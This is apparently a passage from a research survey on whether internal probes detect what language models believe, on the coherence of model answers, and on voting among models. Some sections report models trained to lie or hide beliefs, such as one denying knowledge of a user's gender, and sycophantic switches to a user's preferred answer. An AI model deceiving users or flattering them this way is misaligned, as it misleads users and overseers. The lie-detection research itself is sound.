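Burns and colleagues' method needs no labels, so it can't copy labellers' mistakes. It trains a probe to give "Yes" and "No" probabilities that add up to one and are far from 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can meet this requirement without tracking truth. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question contains the letter z, and the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, which is the best possible score. The same is true of a probe that detects any other yes-or-no property of the question.

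The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether training would pick up an irrelevant feature. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes classified the reviews no better than chance, and many had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

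In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. This doesn't prove that Chinchilla represented what Alice believed because, as the researchers point out, the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

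A further experiment makes that explanation less likely, at least for some probes. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the prompt explained that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method still predicted the answer Alice would give about companies. These probes differed from the others only in the random numbers their training started from.

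Probes trained on labelled examples worked well in all these experiments. Labels can therefore keep a probe from picking up distractions like the word "banana" or Alice's opinion. But because the labels come from people, the probe may still learn what people would say rather than what is true, which is the human simulator problem again.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested labelled probes on models they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one task, Bob's answer was the right sum with its first digit raised by one, so 37 + 15 came to 62. The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 such tasks, then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

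In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the right answer even when the model gave Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the untruthful score of 0.53 to the truthful score of 0.87.

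This is good evidence that a model can represent a right answer while it outputs a wrong one. It doesn't rule out a human simulator, because hardly anyone believes that 37 + 15 is 62, so a probe that detected what most people would say would also have rejected Bob's answers. In one task, Bob's errors did resemble a popular mistake, since he took the largest city in a region to be its capital. But the models had trouble learning that mistake, so their scores with Alice and Bob were too close for the comparison to mean much.

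### Facts, counts and sums

If a probe detects truth in general, it should also work on statements that the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested this with nine tasks, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France |
| One fact with "not" | Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
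| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Counting six cities in two countries | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

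For the first four tasks, probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly by the early or middle layers. For arithmetic and for counting longer lists, they did so only in much later layers, if at all. Counting two cities probably behaves like the factual tasks because a model can check the two facts separately without counting.

A probe that worked perfectly on its own task didn't always work on others. The reversed predictions on sentences with "not" appeared in layers 4 to 10 and then faded, but the failure on counting was more persistent. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the information was in the network but not along the direction that worked for two cities. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

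Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the results. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that first asked "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions for the two were almost at right angles, while differently worded questions gave similar directions. Adding the question also helped some probes. One trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on facts about cities without the question, but scored 0.96 with it.

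The probes seem to detect more than remembered text. One trained on single sums scored 0.96 on simple facts about cities, even without the question, and it's hard to see what sums and city facts share apart from correctness. Sceptics could still attribute the decline on harder statements to memory, since "Paris is in France" appears in many documents and the sentence about Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund appears in few or none. A more ordinary explanation is that an eight-billion-parameter model can't finish a long calculation in one pass through its layers. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so their results don't show how often the model itself would have got the harder statements right.

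### Typos, translations and irrelevant sentences

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in ways that preserved their meaning and truth, such as adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained new probes on each altered version, so if a new probe failed, they could attribute the failure to the model's representation rather than to the probe.

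On the original true and false statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. This happened across ten models and four sets of questions, and also on exam questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, had the steepest decline with one type of probe, although its own true-or-false answers held up slightly better than those of the smaller Llamas.

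Negation was an exception, because new probes separated true from false about as well on negated statements as on ordinary ones. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had shown that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences with "not". The network still represented the distinction between true and false, but the old probes had learned the wrong way to detect it.

The other failures fit the view that the signal depends on how familiar a sentence is, but they don't establish it. Typos can make a sentence hard to understand, and machine translation can change its meaning. Even people who know a fact may fail to recognise it in mangled text.

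Surrounding sentences can shift the signal too. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put a premise before each statement and measured how the probability a probe assigned to the statement changed. For example, "The children are wet" should get a higher probability after "Four children are playing in some water". In one test on science questions with a probe for Llama 2 7B, the average probability of supported conclusions rose from 0.50 without the premise to 0.78 with it, while contradicted conclusions averaged 0.24. A sensible reader would respond similarly, but replacing the premise with random characters changed the probe's output about as much, on average, as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it nearly as much. Irrelevant text affected probes trained with premises less, but still substantially.

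In the same study, when a premise conflicted with the model's own assessment, the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B leaned more than those of the base model towards treating what the prompt asserted as true. This helps the model answer questions about a story or a picture, but it means the probe may be detecting whether a statement is true according to the text. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that context generally pushes the representations of true and false statements further apart, and that relevant context usually changes them more than random context does.

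### Fiction, ethics and flattery

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. It counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it is true in Tolkien's story, although it never happened in reality. A probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other four.

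The breadth of truth directions is often counted in their favour, but it also suggests that they represent something other than correspondence with the world. What is true in Tolkien's story depends on what Tolkien wrote. The labels for the moral statements were based on what people generally recognise as ethical, which comes close to defining truth as consensus. The single property shared by true statements about boiling water, Frodo and honesty in court might be that a well-informed person would accept them.

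The same probes did badly when the honest answer differed from the one the user would accept. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions. They then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. The probes scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies, hardly better than guessing.

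The model may not have been lying. A mathematician's opinion is evidence, so a model that changes its answer might have changed its estimate of what is true, and a probe would then be correct not to flag the answer. But training complicates this explanation. Probes trained on the other kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base model, before post-training, and 0.62 in the chatbot. Post-training seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of ordinary falsehoods.

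Another test began with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers counted true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that tracked the facts would therefore score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. The probes trained on the five kinds of statement again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

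Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. They suggest that a model contains many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one, and that a probe trained on a single kind finds a mixture. If so, a probe can fail to transfer even when a general signal exists. But a probe trained on everything might just combine several separate signals, as they acknowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the internal state along most of the specialised directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers, whereas shifting it along the general one made it slightly less confident in them. The model may therefore not use the general direction to choose its answers.

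### Cities that don't exist

Most probes can only classify a statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) mixed true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Neither name occurs in the real world or in fiction, so a model almost certainly never learned whether the sentence is true. They ran the experiment on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

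Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first added an abstain option to several two-way probes, but the probes still often classified the invented statements as true or false with confidence. They then built a probe from three parts, which check every token of the sentence for signs of "true", "false" and "neither". This probe separated the three groups much better than the two-way probes did and carried over better to new subjects.

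The "true" and "false" directions were nearly independent, whereas they would be exact opposites if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. They scored 1.93 on average on a measure that equals 1 for a single line and 2 for two independent directions. Shifting the model's internal state along the "true" direction changed the probability of the correct next word more than that of a random word. This effect was nearly three times as large as with the difference of means.

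The third signal might mark statements the model has no information about, which would be useful in a chatbot that should sometimes answer "I don't know". It might instead be a response to strange words, since invented names like "Staakess" and "Marbate" look unusual in any sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that invented names need further checks as a stand-in for things a model hasn't learned. A better test might use real but obscure villages.

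A third signal doesn't show that the other two track facts, because a model that only recorded whether its training text supports a claim, contradicts it or never mentions it would also have three signals. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make a related point about labels. We can use a map to check that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but the map doesn't show what the model has learned about Bissau. A probe trained on labels from the map can therefore learn what we know instead of what the model knows.

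### When an internal state counts as a belief

Economists can find out what a person believes by paying for good forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x for an event and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents by announcing certainty, so she does better by reporting what she believes. Nobody can pay a language model this way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore think researchers should look inside the model, where they can read and change every number.

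They propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: it should usually match the facts on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and probability, for example by not rating a statement and its negation as both likely.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it when it produces text.

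A state can meet each condition to a different degree. The evidence for accuracy is strong on simple facts. Random characters can change a probe's verdict, which is evidence against coherence, and the failures on counting and flattery are evidence against uniformity. Experiments that reverse a model's verdict by changing its internal state are evidence that the model uses that state, although Ying and colleagues' general direction did poorly on this condition.

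These conditions are a sensible standard for belief, but they don't fully solve the human simulator problem. A representation of what most people think would be accurate on most subjects, and the model would use it to predict text. It might fail on coherence, but only on questions where majority opinions contradict one another. A model could also adopt its beliefs from the majority, as people often do. So even if a state counts as a belief, it may not follow the evidence.

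Establishing what a model believes is also difficult in practice. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it or learned the sentence as a reflex, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the model may not be wrong.

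The three researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 models that offer better evidence of hidden beliefs. One had learned that its user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée" and, in its written reasoning, attributed the choice to the user's sex. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The translation is unusually clear evidence that this model meets the condition of use.

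Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities reached median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only told to lie, where guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, these accuracies fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, so the comparison was partly biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing a lie detector is circular, because researchers need to know what the model believes, and finding that out already requires a kind of lie detector. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

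### Statements that most people get wrong

The decisive test needs statements for which common opinion is wrong but the model has enough information to determine the truth. For example, if a kettle and a lid cost £2.30 together and the kettle costs £2 more than the lid, many people will say that the lid costs 30p, when it actually costs 15p. If the lid cost 30p, the kettle would cost £2.30 and the pair £2.60.

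Researchers could train a probe only on statements where truth and common belief agree, then apply it to "The lid costs 15p" and "The lid costs 30p", and do the same with many other puzzles. A probe that follows truth should have an AUROC close to 1, and one that follows common opinion should be close to 0. A score near 0.5 would be hard to interpret, since the model might not have worked out the answer at all. The design would need several safeguards:

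1. A survey should confirm that most people choose the wrong answer.
2. The model should reliably reach the right answer when it writes out its working, so that it has the means to know better.
3. The probe should read the statement without that working in the prompt, because Schouten and colleagues' probes responded to earlier sentences.
4. The same probe should succeed on equally hard puzzles that have no tempting wrong answer. If it fails on those too, the difficulty lies in the calculation.
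5. The training text should not contain the solution or a close copy of the puzzle.

The kettle puzzle fails the last requirement. It is a version of the famous bat-and-ball problem, and many books explain why the obvious answer is wrong, so a probe could get it right by tracking what those books say. TruthfulQA has the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt described a careful professor who avoids common myths. We would expect this if the probes were tracking what a speaker would say, though the prompt might also have made the truth easier to detect.

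For facts about the world, researchers could add probes to the harder version of the invented-river experiment, in which nine in ten histories put the flood in autumn, the other records fit only spring, and no document points out the conflict. If a probe trained on ordinary facts rated "The river floods in spring" as true, that rating could not come from the majority view or an expert's correction. Slocum and colleagues' probes for implanted falsehoods come close to this design. But those models had usually learned the truth first, from text that mostly agreed on it, so a probe could identify the falsehoods by detecting the older consensus.

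## Whether a model's answers are consistent with one another

Researchers can apply Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition to a model's answers as well as its internal states, without knowing which answers are right. They can test whether a model that accepts some statements also accepts what follows from them. Full coherence isn't computable, but most of the failures below involve only a few statements and a step or two of reasoning.

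### Three judges and a builder

Three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. He does if he signed a valid contract (p) and broke it (q).

| | p: the contract is valid | q: he broke it | p and q: he owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

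A model that learned from the three opinions and matched their frequencies would give the statements probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These probabilities are coherent, since someone who thought each judge was equally likely to be right would assign the same ones. Turning them into answers can produce contradictions. Always picking the most likely answer kept the answers consistent in the 70/30 example, but here it gives the contradictory set "yes, yes, no" every time. Sampling each answer separately gives a contradictory set with probability 13/27. A model that answers all three questions in one text can avoid this, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. After "yes" to p and "no" to q, only Judge 2's opinion fits, so the best prediction is that the builder owes nothing.

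Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that language models contradict themselves, even when each training text is consistent, partly because they combine judgments from many texts. XLM-RoBERTa, a model from 2019, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

To test this, the researchers simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author consistently ranked some of 200 items, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height. The researchers trained 120 small models from scratch, one on each society's texts. They hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and took the probability the model gave to "taller" as its degree of belief. Where most authors had expressed a view, the model's degree of belief was typically within 0.10 to 0.15 of the share of authors who agreed.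 Where none had, the models still leaned strongly one way, which could be inference or guesswork.

If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Some models broke this rule in as many as one in five of the cases tested. Models contradicted themselves more when the authors' combined votes were also more contradictory (a correlation of 0.54). That leaves most of the variation unexplained, so vote-counting is probably one cause among several. The measure is also stricter than the rules of probability. For three statements that can't all be true, it counts degrees of belief of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as a violation, although a coherent reasoner could hold them. It is closer to a test for contradictions between yes-or-no answers.

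Betz and Richardson's remedy imitates reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method in which people adjust their beliefs until they fit together. The model writes texts that start from its strongest beliefs, then trains on them. Because its original training texts were full of short arguments, the texts it writes often state consequences of those beliefs, including some that it had given a low probability. Training on these consequences raises their probability. In one group of societies, this cut violations from about 15% to under 4%, while further training on Betz and Richardson's own texts brought no comparable improvement. The simulated societies had no true ranking, so the experiment can't show whether the revised beliefs were more accurate.

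Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, next asked whether such models can be said to hold rational degrees of belief. After pretraining, 60 similar models broke the rules of probability and logic, and self-training again brought them closer to following them. The researchers then introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued to train on their own texts adjusted their other beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes. This counts against the sceptics' strong conclusion that no model trained on text could hold a consistent body of claims, at least for a language whose only topic is who is taller than whom.

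### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.55. As in logical induction, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Someone who trusts both prices will pay 1.15 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.15 whether or not A is true.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all. Asher and Bhar predicted in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) that language models would be open to Dutch books because they handle "not" badly.

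In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions, covering four basic ranges and their combinations, each in a separate session. They then measured the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities, with bets that add up to one unit. For the pair above, the trader sells half a ticket of each kind and makes 0.075. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, since lowering each by 0.075, from 0.6 and 0.55 to 0.525 and 0.475, would make them add up to one.

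In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. At these prices, a trader could buy a third of a ticket on each range, sell a third of a ticket on the combined one, and make 0.011.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Correcting their answers would therefore take changes of about 0.2 and 20 percentage points, respectively. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), though the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. This doesn't show that coherence causes accuracy, because a generally better model may do better at both.

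The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Its contradictions were mostly not random, since 95% of its answers were identical in five repeats. Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence about tenfold. A user's remark that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70% had one of the largest effects, and even a mention of that morning's coffee had some effect. The model became more coherent when given a count of how many past returns fell in each range, but less coherent when told to count them itself.

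When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently make its answers coherent when it had all the questions together, but it had no chance to do so in separate sessions. Most people ask a chatbot one question at a time, so separate sessions are closer to ordinary use.

### The same question in other words

A single extra word can also cause incoherence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. The researchers asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add to one. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways,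 from the first word of its answer and from a number it wrote.

| Model and method | Average distance from 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen's two sets of probabilities erred in opposite directions, so some of the incoherence comes from how the questions were asked rather than from a settled opinion in the model. Written reasoning might have helped, but the researchers had switched it off for Qwen. Jev's errors were smaller but systematic. Its probabilities for the three labels should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. Putting all ten questions about an item into one request made no difference to Jev, whereas grouping questions did make a difference to GPT-OSS-120B in the stock experiment, possibly because Jev doesn't write its answers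 out as text and so can't use one answer as input for the next.

Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that some incoherence follows from the training objective. Suppose that 70% of formal documents assert A and 70% of informal ones deny it. The best possible predictor gives A a probability of 0.7 in a formal text and 0.3 in an informal one. If these probabilities were prices for a bet on A, a trader could buy the bet at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and keep 0.4 whether or not A is true. More data or a bigger network won't change this, because the predictor already predicts the text as well as possible.

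Dragonevskiy grants that it is reasonable for the predictor to use style, since style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's choice of language or wording is no evidence about A. The argument supports the sceptics' view that prediction alone needn't give a model one stable opinion. It covers only the pretraining objective, so post-training could still make the answers agree.

He looked for such gaps in four small chatbots with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, all four had a median profit below 0.05, which he had decided in advance to count as negligible. The gaps were larger between two formats, a yes–no question in Russian and a true–false question in English. The average profit was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly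 coherent about capital cities, but its median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48 on which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer. The format seems to have affected its answers most on topics where its knowledge was weakest.

Dragonevskiy later found that the 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that does this can score well without any grounds for its confidence, as long as it answers "yes" to a claim and "no" to its negation.

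### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. In their tests, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could usually reverse a statement if it was in the prompt.

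The models that Detkov and Thomson trained in 2026 also failed to reverse facts about parents and children, so the weakness did not end with GPT-4. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists incomplete logical generalisation of this kind among the failures that persist in even the largest models. Chatbots can now work around the weakness, for example by searching the web or by listing candidates and checking each one's parents, but neither method puts the reversed fact into the model's weights.

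How a model uses a fact in its prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it uses the same fact when it is stored in its weights. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might be unable to say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died. If told that he lived from 1889 to 1977, the model may get the answer right and also recognise that he can't have lived in the 21st century. A model can be poor at drawing consequences during training and good at drawing them while it writes, so a flat claim that models do or don't reason is hard to defend.

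Reasoning in the prompt also fails more often when the chain is long. In *DEDUCE*, Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They gave each model the problem, sometimes with the first few steps of a correct solution, and checked whether it got the later steps right. The share of correct values fell by 15% to 30% as the number of steps the model had to work out rose from one to five. Supplying more of the earlier steps made little difference if the number left to work out stayed the same.

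Occasional errors at each step can cause a decline like this, even if the model isn't missing a rule of logic. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, five in a row will all be right only 77% of the time. Pandey and colleagues found more errors in calculation than in logic, and those errors spread to later steps.

They attribute the models' near-perfect scores on the unaltered problems to memorisation. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because they kept only problems that all the models had solved in their original version. The six models date from 2024 and were not leading systems even then, so the figures are a poor guide to how far current models can reason before making mistakes.

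### Training a model to agree with itself

Since models are better at drawing consequences in text than in their weights, Akyürek and colleagues use the first ability to improve the second. Their method, deductive closure training, works like this:

1. Start with a statement, either from a trusted source or written by the model.
2. Have the model write some statements that follow from it and some that contradict it.
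3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true.
4. Find the most probable way of labelling them all true or false that respects the logical relations between them.
5. Train the model on the result.

Suppose the model gives "Penguins can fly" a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to a consequence, "A penguin can fly over a fence", and 0.9 to a contradictory statement, "Penguins are flightless birds". If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, and this labelling scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the first is false, the best labelling makes the second false and the third true, and scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The method therefore labels "Penguins can fly" false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

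Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with claims from CREAK, the set of true and false statements that Liu, Casper and colleagues had used to compare probes with answers. No outside source supplied any of the training statements:

| Training | Accuracy on CREAK |
|---|---|
| None, with four examples in the prompt | 71.7% |
| The model's starting statements only | 80.0% |
| Consequences and contradictions added, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
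| The full method | 83.5% |

Accuracy rose, and leaving out the consistency step lowered it by six points. But training on the starting statements alone produced most of the gain, and the full method's additional gain was within the margin of error. Much of the improvement may have come from practice at judging claims. With trusted starting statements, the method also improved results on reversed facts and on questions about new information.

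Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method raises the probability of a right answer under two conditions. The model's answers to related questions must be right often enough, and seeing a right answer must help enough with the next question. Popular misconceptions can break the first condition. If the model gave the fence statement 0.9 and the flightless one 0.1, these errors would support each other, and the same calculation would strengthen its belief that penguins can fly.

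Pres and colleagues want developers to build consistency into post-training more generally. Developers would reward a model for giving answers to related questions that fit together, in addition to the usual reward for good individual answers. One use would be to reduce sycophancy, since a model should give the same answer to a factual question whatever opinion the user expresses. Pres and colleagues keep the usual reward because a model could otherwise earn the consistency reward by, for example, giving everyone the same useless answer. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

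Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to be consistent, without a link to known facts, can make it less accurate. He penalised a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters by the largest profit a trader could make from its answers. The median profit on statements and their negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 in models trained only on a factual task. But in two of four runs, the model's accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some of the failed models gave everything a probability near 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but not with the facts.

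He then added a penalty for probabilities that were far from the truth on statements whose truth he knew. In ten new runs, the median profit on negations fell to 0.0015 and the average profit between the two formats fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Factual accuracy was 84.8%, against 83.2% without the consistency penalty. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the consistency penalty didn't clearly raise accuracy and lowered it little, if at all. When he kept the penalty on known statements but removed the trader, the gap between formats didn't shrink, so the trader caused that improvement. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model still fell to about chance on factual questions.

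Making a model's probabilities coherent should make them somewhat more accurate. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to A and 0.55 to not-A. Changing these to 0.525 and 0.475 reduces the total squared error by 0.011, whether A is true or false. Dragonevskiy extends a known theorem to show that such a correction always reduces this error. The correction works regardless of what is true because it uses no information about what is true, and for the same reason it can't show whether A is true.

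The effect on yes-or-no accuracy is less predictable. Correcting an untrained model's probabilities after the fact raised accuracy on statements and their negations from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs of equivalent statements with different wording, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, because forcing two answers to agree sometimes pulled the better one towards the worse.

### Which answer to change

Training a model to be consistent can change a correct answer to match a wrong one, because a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its stated rules predict its behaviour. If the model says it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, training can teach it either to refuse or to state a more permissive rule, and the reward for consistency is equally high in both cases.

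XLM-RoBERTa's answers about the three cities present the same choice. Reversing any one of the three removes the contradiction:

| Answer reversed | Resulting order, north to south |
|---|---|
| Warsaw is north of Berlin | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw |
| Berlin is north of Paris | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin |
| Paris is north of Warsaw | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris |

None of these is right. The true order is Berlin, Warsaw, Paris, so two of the original answers were false, and a method that changes as few answers as possible will produce an order that is consistent but wrong. Three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, and consistency rules out only two of them. Ten cities can be put in more than 3.6 million consistent orders, only one of which is true.

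Probabilities can also be coherent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, and Dragonevskiy notes that no trader can exploit a coherent flat-Earther through logic alone. Consistency becomes useful once some answers have independent support. If an atlas confirms that Berlin is north of Warsaw and Warsaw is north of Paris, a consistent model will also put Berlin north of Paris without anyone having to look it up.

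## Whether agreement among models is evidence of truth

When developers have no reference to check an answer against, they often put the question to several models, or to one model many times, and take the most common answer. How strongly agreement supports the answer depends on how often the models are right and how often they make the same mistakes.

### When voting helps

Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.31, exactly four with probability 0.36, and all five with probability 0.17. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. Other cases turn out differently:

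| Each voter is right | Majority of five, independent errors | Majority of five, every error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 40% |

With more independent voters, the 84% would approach 100% and the 32% would approach zero, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win even if most voters are wrong, which is how GPT-2 outperformed Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts.

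The majority answer among one model's samples can be wrong by chance, or because the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes mathematically. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 25 samples is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If it answers correctly only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 15% and 2%. Extra samples identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, but they don't show whether that answer is right.

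Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's most common answer is wrong. GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement correlated positively with accuracy in every comparison Ding made, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

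### Five models and five voting rules

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan et al., 2026) tested voting among model answers on questions whose answers a program can't easily check. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training data ended. The researchers drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and also pooled all 125.

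They tried a simple majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and a rule called "surprisingly popular". The last rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but on average they expect 92% to say yes. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no". The rule works when a minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted.

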